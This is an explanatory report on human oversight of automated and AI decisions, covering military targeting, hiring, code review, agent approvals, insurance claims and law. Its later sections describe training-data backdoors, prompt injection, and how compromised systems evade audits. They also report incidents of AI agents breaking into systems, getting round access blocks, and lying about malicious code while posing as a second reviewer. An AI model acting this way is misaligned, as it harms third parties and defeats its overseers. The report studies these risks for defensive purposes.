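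The doctrine also includes a warning that relying only on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires clear ethical guidelines, but it does not provide those guidelines. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That statement describes current practice, so it could be true even if the doctrine includes plans for a different approach.

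The need for speed also varies greatly between targets. A decision about a missile that will arrive in 40 seconds has to be fast, but one about a building that has stood in the same place for ten years is much less urgent. Staff can check a list of fixed sites weeks ahead, so they have little reason to rush approval, even though an opening assault may need to hit everything at once before the enemy can disperse.

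Ukraine provides a different argument, because operators there often lose contact with their weapons. A pilot flies a small attack drone by watching its camera feed over a radio link, and both armies jam those links, especially close to the target. One solution is to let the pilot choose a target on the screen and have software steer the drone through the last few hundred metres. The pilot still decides what to hit but can no longer call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. A drone that searches an area and selects its own target would also take that decision away from the pilot.

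Autonomy could also save drone pilots' lives. Pilots often work within range of enemy drones and artillery, and each side hunts the other's pilots. If jamming stops seven of every ten drones, a crew has to launch more than three on average for each one that gets through. Onboard guidance that cut the losses to three in ten would lower that average to less than one and a half, so the crew would spend less time exposed. Software that flies most of the route could also let the crew sit further back.

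This argument justifies letting the drone steer itself, but doesn't by itself justify letting it choose what to attack. Both sides also now use fibre-optic cables, which give the pilot a link that radio jamming can't cut but reduce the drone's range and manoeuvrability. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who sees Minab as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

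Machine recognition may also be worse in the field than the argument assumes. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers in an American corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Maven has probably improved since then, but the drop in snow suggests that an average accuracy figure may not hold when the weather, the camouflage or the enemy's vehicles change.

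### The case for more

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, bases its case mainly on unpredictability. A person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). That makes it hard to apply the law, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is disproportionate to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. Whether an attack is proportionate can change from one hour to the next. For example, it may be lawful to attack a fuel truck on an empty road but not once it is parked outside a clinic.

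The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the others. Opponents can reply that the laws of war already apply to every weapon, and that an operator can make an autonomous weapon fairly predictable by limiting where, when and at what it may fire. The effects of a ship's gun that fires only at objects approaching at missile speed, in an empty patch of sea and for ten minutes, may be easier to foresee than those of an approved strike on a building nobody has observed for years. This argument is strong, but opponents who make it partly concede the ICRC's point, because such limits are close to the restrictions the ICRC wants. The real disagreement is over weapons that target people, because a person's status is much harder to determine from sensor data than a missile's speed.

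The UN human rights office is also concerned that if nobody chose the target, it may be difficult to hold anyone responsible for a wrongful death. But human approval doesn't guarantee accountability, as the Minab strike shows. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that more than 120 days after the strike, the US government had neither accepted blame directly nor formally released any findings, although the military had evidence almost at once. Human approval does leave a chain of people whom investigators can question about what they knew. It is a separate moral question whether some decisions should stay with people for reasons of dignity or responsibility, even where machines are more accurate.

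The human rights office also warned that, without a ban, armed groups and criminals could more easily get autonomous weapons that target people. A treaty could limit what companies may legally make and sell, and so what criminal gangs could buy or steal, even though it wouldn't bind the gangs themselves. This would work less well if the weapons can be made mainly from a commercial drone and free software.

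Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control. The main difficulty is defining meaningful control. A rule that requires a person to press a button would be easy to verify, but the Minab strike would have complied with it. A useful rule would have to specify what the person must know before pressing the button, and that would be harder to write and much harder for another state to inspect.

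### The rules as they stand

In the United States, the main rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before they enter service. The definition of an autonomous weapon is disputed. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions rather than replacing them.

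In June 2026, the administration ordered an update to the directive and the president told the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). By early December, the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version.

The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. The command is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to a memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Its approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems and win "the cost exchange", but the mission's wording doesn't specify who must approve a strike. The number of drones may affect human control as much as policy does.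 A pilot can fly one drone by hand, but a person responsible for 50 can't watch 50 camera feeds, so having many more drones than pilots will tend to move people from approving strikes to supervising the drones.

Governments have made their strongest promises of human control for nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use them, and joined Britain and France in a similar pledge. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political statements with no inspections to verify them, and Russia did not take part in either of the joint ones.

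The word "informing" may be the most important part of the American commitment. No government is likely to let software launch a nuclear missile, but a president with a few minutes to respond depends on information from warning systems. In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistakenly signaled that American missiles were incoming. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because an attack with so few missiles made little sense and ground radar showed nothing. A leader who gets a single AI-written summary of all the sensors would still count as a human in the loop, but might have no second source to check it against and no reason to doubt it.

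The main international talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Halfway through the November conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

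The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. It gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. Because the convention's members decide by consensus, a few determined states can keep the result voluntary.

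Even a binding agreement might leave out much of what armies now do with AI. Before the conference, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* what an instrument on autonomous weapons would mean for civilians and for algorithmic warfare. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and Directive 3000.09 also covers weapon systems. Maven, however, is planning software, and a Tomahawk fired at coordinates that people have approved doesn't select its own target. The laws of war applied in full at Minab, but rules written only for autonomous weapons would not have required anyone to check whether the building was still a barracks.

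## How do human checks work in business decisions?

Most decisions that companies automate matter less than a missile strike or a brain scan, but there are far more of them. An insurer may settle thousands of claims a day. Companies can also undo many mistakes, for example by refunding a payment or restoring yesterday's version of their software. It is therefore often reasonable to let a decision go ahead and correct it later.

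Someone has to notice the mistake first, though, and business reviewers are badly placed to do so. Their employers often reward them for finishing cases quickly, and they rarely meet the people their decisions affect. A job applicant whom software wrongly rejects usually can't tell that anything went wrong.

Like Kandikatla and Radeljić, Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim of the insurance broker Marsh would match human oversight to the stakes. They write in an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that a customer-service chatbot may need a person's approval to issue a reimbursement, but not to tell a customer where to find a form. This rule doesn't account for volume. If a company gets 5,000 reimbursement requests a day and each takes two minutes to check, it needs about 21 full-time reviewers.

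### Hiring

The usual argument for letting managers overrule a hiring test is that they notice things about an applicant that the test misses. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined this argument using records from 15 companies hiring for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred.

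The records cover nearly 266,000 hires, about a third of them made after the companies introduced the test. The main measure of success was how long people stayed. Half left within 99 days, after the companies had paid for weeks of training. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 25%.

The researchers then looked at overrides, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the overrides they could have made, but some made many more than others. Workers' stays in the job were about 6% shorter when the manager's override rate was one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between managers). At the companies that measured output per hour, overruling the test did not seem to bring in more productive workers either.

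Nobody assigned managers to override more or less often, so the comparison could be misleading. The records also don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down would appear to have ignored the test. But the result held when the researchers used only cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs. They also looked at applicants whom a manager passed over for someone rated red but hired in a later month. Greens who had been passed over stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired first, and yellows stayed about 12% longer.

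These managers would probably have done better if they had overruled the test less often. The finding may not carry over to skilled work or teamwork, where an interview could reveal more. The managers also didn't usually supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

A reviewer may also put in less effort when the system's advice is good. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answer for each one. Some recruiters worked alone. Others received advice from an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and they knew how accurate theirs was.

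Recruiters with any of the AIs did better than those without one, but those with the 75% AI made more accurate decisions than those with the 85% AI and spent longer on each application. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a score that included the recruiters' confidence, but not on a count of correct decisions. It came mainly from experienced recruiters, who were more willing to depart from the AI's advice, which helped them when they had the weakest AI but hurt them when they had the perfect one.

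Dell'Acqua concludes that a company may get better decisions by giving its staff a less accurate AI. Adopting that policy on this evidence would be risky, because he compared the groups of recruiters with each other, not with the AI working alone. A company could get 85% accuracy by using the better AI without recruiters.

Neither study tested a modern language model. In a more recent experiment, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) gave AI a different role, interviewing job applicants. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or their choice of the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test. Interviews by AI led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still employed after 30 days than interviews by human recruiters. Professional recruiters had not predicted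 these increases.

These increases are among all applicants. The number of people starting work and the number still there a month later rose by almost the same proportion, so the AI interviews seem to have helped recruiters find a larger number of suitable people, rather than people who stayed longer. The experiment supports dividing the work as Vaccaro and colleagues suggested, with the AI gathering the information and a person deciding. It doesn't show whether recruiters are good at catching an AI's mistakes, because the AI made no decisions for them to check.

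### Reviewing code written by AI

Before a company changes its software, a second developer usually checks the proposed change, called a pull request. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. The developers reached it ten months later, when AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests.

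| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total had also tripled, roughly nine times as many changes were merged without human review.

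Software quality did not obviously suffer. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that these measures miss many defects and don't show whether the code will be hard to maintain. Some faults may also take longer to find if fewer people read the code. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so its experience may not be typical.

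*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) that showed no sign of AI use, a rate that has barely changed since early 2024. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests that showed signs of AI use. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive contributors caused most of it.

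*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests closed without an explicit review. Developers with little ownership of the code got these requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than a project's core members did. A cautious team would do the reverse, because newcomers are less likely to know what a change might break.

### Approving an AI agent's requests

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and can run commands on the user's computer. The simplest way to keep it under human oversight is to have it ask for approval before each risky step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

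Users may approve most commands even when they read them, since most of the commands are harmless. To test whether users notice dangerous ones, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. They detected it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests.

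Anthropic's automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the detection rate to 89.6%. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing user approval with the automated check as the default for many customers. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic sells the product and ran the study, and the testers might have been more careful if they had been protecting their own work. The company also doesn't report how often its check blocks a harmless command. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these weaknesses to explain easily.

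Users are much more critical when the agent shows them a plan for the whole task, and reject 39% of plans. Some of those rejections must come from users changing their minds rather than spotting a danger. But a plan gives the user one meaningful question to answer instead of many small ones, and she knows better than the agent what she wants. Experienced users also seem to prefer being on the loop. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they approve fewer single steps but interrupt the agent more often during complex tasks.

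### Knight Capital

An agent that asks for permission waits for the answer. Trading software can't wait, because prices change within fractions of a second, so the people responsible for it are on the loop at best. Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, discovered on 1 August 2012 how little that can achieve. Its software was ordinary code rather than AI, but it placed orders by itself. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share trading, described the failure in an order of October 2013:

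1. A technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work.
2. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function, and that function was still on the eighth server.
3. When the market opened, the eighth server started sending orders over and over, because the old function no longer registered that earlier orders had gone through.
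4. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which made those servers behave in the same way.
5. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than four million trades.

Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Outside investors had to rescue it within days, and it merged with a rival the next year.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent 97 internal emails that mentioned an error, but the company had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them. The main monitoring screen showed the firm's positions but raised no alarm, so someone had to notice the problem and understand it. Ten minutes spent on diagnosis cost about $100 million, and the staff's first attempt at a fix made things worse.

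The account that held the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped trading when the account exceeded it. Knight ended the episode with positions worth about $6.65 billion. At that average pace, the account would have passed its limit in about a second. A person can't limit a loss that grows faster than she can react, but an automatic stop could have prevented nearly all of Knight's loss.

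### Did Cigna's doctors review the claims they refused?

Cigna, a large American health insurer, uses software that compares the code for a patient's test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses Cigna will pay for. If they don't match, a Cigna doctor signs the refusal. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica reported that the doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to sign 50 refusals.

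At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. At two minutes each, they would take 10,000 hours.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the software was simple sorting technology, not AI, and helped it pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said that these checks took place after treatment, so no patient went without care because of them, and that patients and doctors could appeal or resubmit a claim.

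Even if much of this is true, it doesn't answer the main charge. Matching two codes may not require a doctor, and the software may do it more accurately than a person. But in that case the signature added no check, even though it suggested that a doctor had considered the claim. The patients may still have received their care, but some were billed for it. ProPublica also reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, so appeals would not correct most wrong refusals.

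Customers sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue, without finding that Cigna broke the law.

### What the law counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan or a job usually has such an effect. According to guidance from European regulators, adding a token reviewer does not exempt a decision from this rule. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider the relevant information, which a person who signs off 50 refusals in ten seconds probably has not done.

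The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score for how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, but did not say how much reliance that requires. A lender and a credit agency therefore can't escape Article 22 just by splitting the work between them.

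Article 22 allows a company to automate any decision that doesn't significantly affect a person, such as how to sort a queue or when to send reminders. A company can also automate significant decisions if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person must be able to get a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. An online lender may therefore be able to refuse loans automatically, as long as a person hears appeals.

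The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that companies use to select job applicants, manage workers, assess people's credit or price life and health insurance. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, guard against automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. Companies that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties cover much of what real oversight needs, but they don't generally require a person to approve each decision. Under the Act, an employer could let software reject applicants while a trained person monitors it and can intervene, although Article 22 of the GDPR may still apply.

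Companies also have more time to prepare, because an amending law that came into force in July postponed the start of the duties for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028.

In September 2026 California banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. A ban of this kind still allows software to measure workers' output, pick out the weakest and recommend whom to dismiss, as long as a person makes the decision. If clicking "approve" on a list of names counts as making the decision, the ban will change very little.

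California's privacy regulator sets a more demanding test in separate rules. Businesses that automate significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, must follow these rules from January 2027. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the system's output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A business that meets this test avoids the rules' duties for automated decisions, such as notifying people in advance and, in many cases, letting them opt out.

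## How does a compromised system differ from one that makes mistakes?

A loan officer with the knowledge, information and authority that California's rules require is well placed to catch a system's errors. If an attacker controls the system, she may review a bad loan carefully and still approve it, because the system supplies the facts on her screen. Her record with ordinary errors is therefore weak evidence of how she would do against a compromised system.

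### Where a compromise can enter

| Where it enters | Example | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Someone plants documents in the text a model learns from | Every copy of the model |
| The model | Someone alters the finished model before a hospital installs it | Every copy made from the altered version |
| Material the system reads in use | A job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction | The cases in which the system reads that material |
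| Software suppliers | An update to a component contains malicious code | Every customer who installs the update |
| Insiders | An employee changes the rules for approving payments | Whatever the employee has access to |
| The system's own actions | An agent that was refused some data breaks in to get it | Whatever the agent can reach |

These routes overlap. For example, an attacker who infiltrated a contractor that writes training examples would compromise the system through both an insider and the training data. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), a government cyber-security agency, names three weaknesses that give attackers new ways in: giving the system too much access, relying on untrusted inputs, and automating actions without adequate safeguards.

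An agent can exceed its orders without an attacker's involvement. Because it does so to complete its task, its actions aren't random errors. If a rule blocks the task, the agent may look for a way around it.

### Poisoned training data

Developers train large language models mostly on text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. Larger models would then be harder to attack, because they learn from more text.

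*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption. The researchers came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models for the government, and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents intended to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In this experiment, the behaviour was producing gibberish.

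The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text, or about one part in 600,000.

The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a model into an assistant. They gave an existing model a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The model still refused such requests without the trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

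The study shows that a large amount of clean text doesn't by itself protect a model, but not how likely an attack on a commercial model is. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, and their largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones. Producing gibberish is also a much simpler behaviour than approving loans for certain people. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, so some backdoors may fade before a model reaches its users.

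### Instructions hidden in what a system reads

Far more people can influence what a system reads in use than can influence its training data. A recruiter's AI system reads CVs written by applicants, and a bank's system reads emails from customers. In a prompt injection, someone puts an instruction into this kind of material and the system follows it.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the centre's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that this weakness may never be completely fixed. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older problem in which a website's database runs text from a visitor as if it were a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model can't reliably separate them, because it only predicts the next piece of text from everything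 it has been given, including the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's CV.

He calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A deputy here is a system that an outsider can trick into using powers the outsider lacks. An organisation should therefore limit those powers with fixed rules outside the model. He endorses the suggestion that a system reading a stranger's message should have no more privileges than the stranger. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, a language model may be the wrong tool.

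The post argues from how these models work and doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed. It acknowledges that training and filters can make attacks harder. For a bank, though, the worst case matters more than the usual one, and David C describes the worst case as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools.

### What 99.9% accuracy leaves out

Suppose a company's system handles 100,000 payments a year, averaging $500, and sends 99.9% of them to the right account. If the other 100 are a random selection, about $50,000 goes to the wrong accounts. If a thief chooses which 100 to redirect, and picks payments of $50,000 each, the company loses $5 million. The system is 99.9% accurate in both cases, but the loss is 100 times as large in the second.

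The company may not even have measured the accuracy that matters. Suppose the system has a backdoor, and let *q* be the share of test cases that contain the trigger, *a* the accuracy without the trigger and *b* the accuracy with it. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − *q*) × *a* + *q* × *b*.

If no test case contains the trigger, *q* is zero and the measured accuracy is *a*. A system that is right 99.9% of the time without the trigger therefore scores 99.9%, even if it is always wrong when the trigger is present. Including the trigger in one test case in 10,000 would lower the score only to 99.89%. Once the system is in use, the attacker decides how often the trigger appears.

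Even a large audit that finds no bad decisions is reassuring only if later cases resemble the audited ones, and an attacker can break that assumption by waiting until the audit is over. In *Threat hunters think about AI risk differently*, McNamara, who looks for intruders in US Army networks, makes a similar distinction between asking whether a system works under expected conditions and asking how it behaves when someone is trying to manipulate it. McNamara notes that a poisoned model may be wrong from its first day in use without any obvious sign.

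Tests can also miss an agent's unauthorised actions if they are rare. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cyber-security tests and found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, so a sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including one. All three happened after a configuration mistake gave the models internet access that they had been told they did not have. The rate could be very different in ordinary use.

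An attacker can also choose when a system fails. If 100 payments go astray by accident over a year, about two a week, the company can find the first few and fix the fault. A thief can redirect all 100 in one afternoon. Accidental errors sometimes cluster too, as Knight Capital's did, but an attacker can time failures for the day they will do the most damage, or spread them out to stay hidden.

Bad decisions from a compromised system may look ordinary. If people review only the decisions that the system marks as low-confidence, a compromised system can avoid review by reporting high confidence. If it also writes the log, the audit may find nothing unusual. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards at once. Reviewers' measured detection rates are a poor guide here because they come mostly from mistakes that nobody designed to evade review.

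An attack can also leave traces that an honest mistake does not. David C expects attackers to need several attempts, so a log of failed actions could give an early warning. An agent that exceeds its orders may contact sites it has no reason to visit. Such activity alerted the operator in the first of two incidents in 2026.

### The maintainer who refused the code

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving one of its test systems. The institute had been running AI agents on a cyber-security challenge, with access to the open internet and the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

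In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. One of the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, rejected it.

The agent had tried to fake support for its change, according to an excerpt from the institute's technical paper reproduced by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. After a bystander warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it, then used a second account to pose as another person who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. Anyone who only counted opinions would have seen two people vouching for the change and one objecting, but the maintainer could check the code itself.

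One refusal doesn't show how often maintainers would catch such code. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. Its own staff also noticed the behaviour late. It had begun on 25 July, and the alert came from the institute's general security monitoring because there was no dedicated monitoring of the test as it ran. Staff stopped every run within an hour of finding out.

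The institute can't say whether the agent understood that its targets were real, and misconfiguration made some of the tasks look impossible to solve within the rules. Willison thinks the attacks were unsurprising given the open internet access and missing filters. That is a fair criticism of the test, but organisations also misconfigure systems and may not have a security team watching.

### The Medicare portal

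Nobody stopped the second incident while it was happening. An internal OpenAI agent, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending in Australia. It failed to get non-public data from one government agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, in Australian time, partly from documents tabled in parliament:

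- **19 June:** the agent gets into the portal and retrieves both public and non-public data.
- **12 August:** by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review covering billions of past runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September:** the agency's staff see the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
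- **15 September:** the agency confirms the portal's weakness for itself.

The government heard about the Medicare breach 83 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find it and then at least another 29 to report it. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that the government's own systems had not detected it. They quote Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the portal had blocked the agent, which "found a way around those blocks".

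The harm seems to have been limited. The portal held combined statistics on healthcare use, and OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. But an agent that had altered the figures or reached a more sensitive system would have had the same 83 days.

OpenAI had records of what its agent did but did not examine them in time. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), OpenAI has since told parliament that it watches tests as they run, and that this allowed it to report a separate breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. Until now, companies could decide whether to report such breaches. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that Australia plans to introduce a law in 2027 that makes reporting compulsory.

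### What a reviewer can add

A reviewer is most useful against a compromised system when she has evidence it can't alter. Suppose an AI system asks a payments officer to approve a transfer to a supplier's new bank account. She can call the supplier on the number in the original paper contract. A call to a number shown on the system's screen would provide much weaker evidence, because whoever changed the account could have changed the number too.

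For the same reason, confirmation must come from an independent source. The second account in the AISI incident came from the same agent as the first, although it looked like independent support. Services Australia handled OpenAI's email better, because its own staff tested the portal before treating the weakness as confirmed.

The reviewer also needs a way to stop the system from outside it, because an instruction typed into a compromised system might do nothing. AISI's staff could end the runs and isolate the machines without the agents' cooperation. A payments officer needs something similar, such as a way to have the bank hold all outgoing transfers.

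If a reviewer sees only the system's own account, and a compromised system makes bad payments look exactly like good ones, she has no basis for treating them differently and will stop both at the same rate. If she wrongly stops 1% of good payments, she will catch about 1% of bad ones. If she becomes more suspicious and stops 10% of all payments, she will catch 10% of the bad ones but also delay 10% of the good ones. More time with the same screen won't help, and neither will an explanation that the system writes.

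A human reviewer may still slow a thief down, because each payment has to wait for her approval. She can also notice that the system has suddenly requested 50 transfers in an hour, provided the system doesn't control the count. But an attacker can target the reviewer or the channels she relies on, such as her screen, her phone or the alerts she receives.

### Corrupt employees and compromised models

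Organisations already have safeguards against people who abuse their position. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 report on workplace fraud covered 1,921 cases, with a median loss of $145,000. A typical fraud lasted 12 months before detection, and tips exposed 43% of the frauds. These figures exclude undetected frauds, but they show that people, as an alternative to AI, are far from perfectly secure.

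The main difference is how far the damage can spread. Suppose a bank has 50 loan officers who each decide 2,000 applications a year. One corrupt officer can affect 2,000 applications. If the bank replaces all of them with copies of one model and someone has planted a backdoor in it, all 100,000 applications are exposed.

That doesn't necessarily make the model riskier on average. Suppose each officer has a 1% chance of being corrupt in a given year, independently of the others, and the model has a 1% chance of being compromised.

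| | 50 loan officers | One model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of applications exposed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that any are exposed | 39% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100,000 are exposed | Practically zero | 1% |

The bank should expect a small fraud every few years with the officers, whereas with the model it will probably have none for decades, but a single compromise could ruin the bank. The equal probabilities are only an assumption. Some compromises of a model are also narrower. For example, a prompt injection in one applicant's documents may affect only that application.

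Banks limit corruption partly by requiring two people to approve a large payment, so that a thief needs an accomplice. Two copies of the same model don't provide this protection, because a backdoor in one is also in the other. Colleagues can also notice when someone behaves strangely or spends more than their salary would allow, and many report it. A model has no private life that could reveal a problem, although it also can't be bribed or threatened.

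An organisation can investigate a model after the fact more easily than an employee, whose past work it can't replay. It can search the records of everything the model did, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their past runs, and test a copy repeatedly. It can also withdraw every copy of a compromised model at once, if it has a clean version to restore or enough trained people to do the work in the meantime.

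## How can the remaining risk from a compromised system be estimated?

A firm can estimate the residual risk of a thief taking over its payment system by breaking the question into parts, as engineers do for nuclear power stations and aircraft. Nobody can know whether a takeover will happen next year, and the estimate will be rough, but it can show which safeguard reduces the risk most and which assumption affects the estimate most.

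### The parts of the estimate

The firm needs four estimates, in this order:

1. how likely a compromise is in a given year, by any route;
2. how much harm the compromised system would attempt;
3. how likely each safeguard is to fail once the system is compromised;
4. how much harm the system does before someone or something stops it.

The expected loss is then

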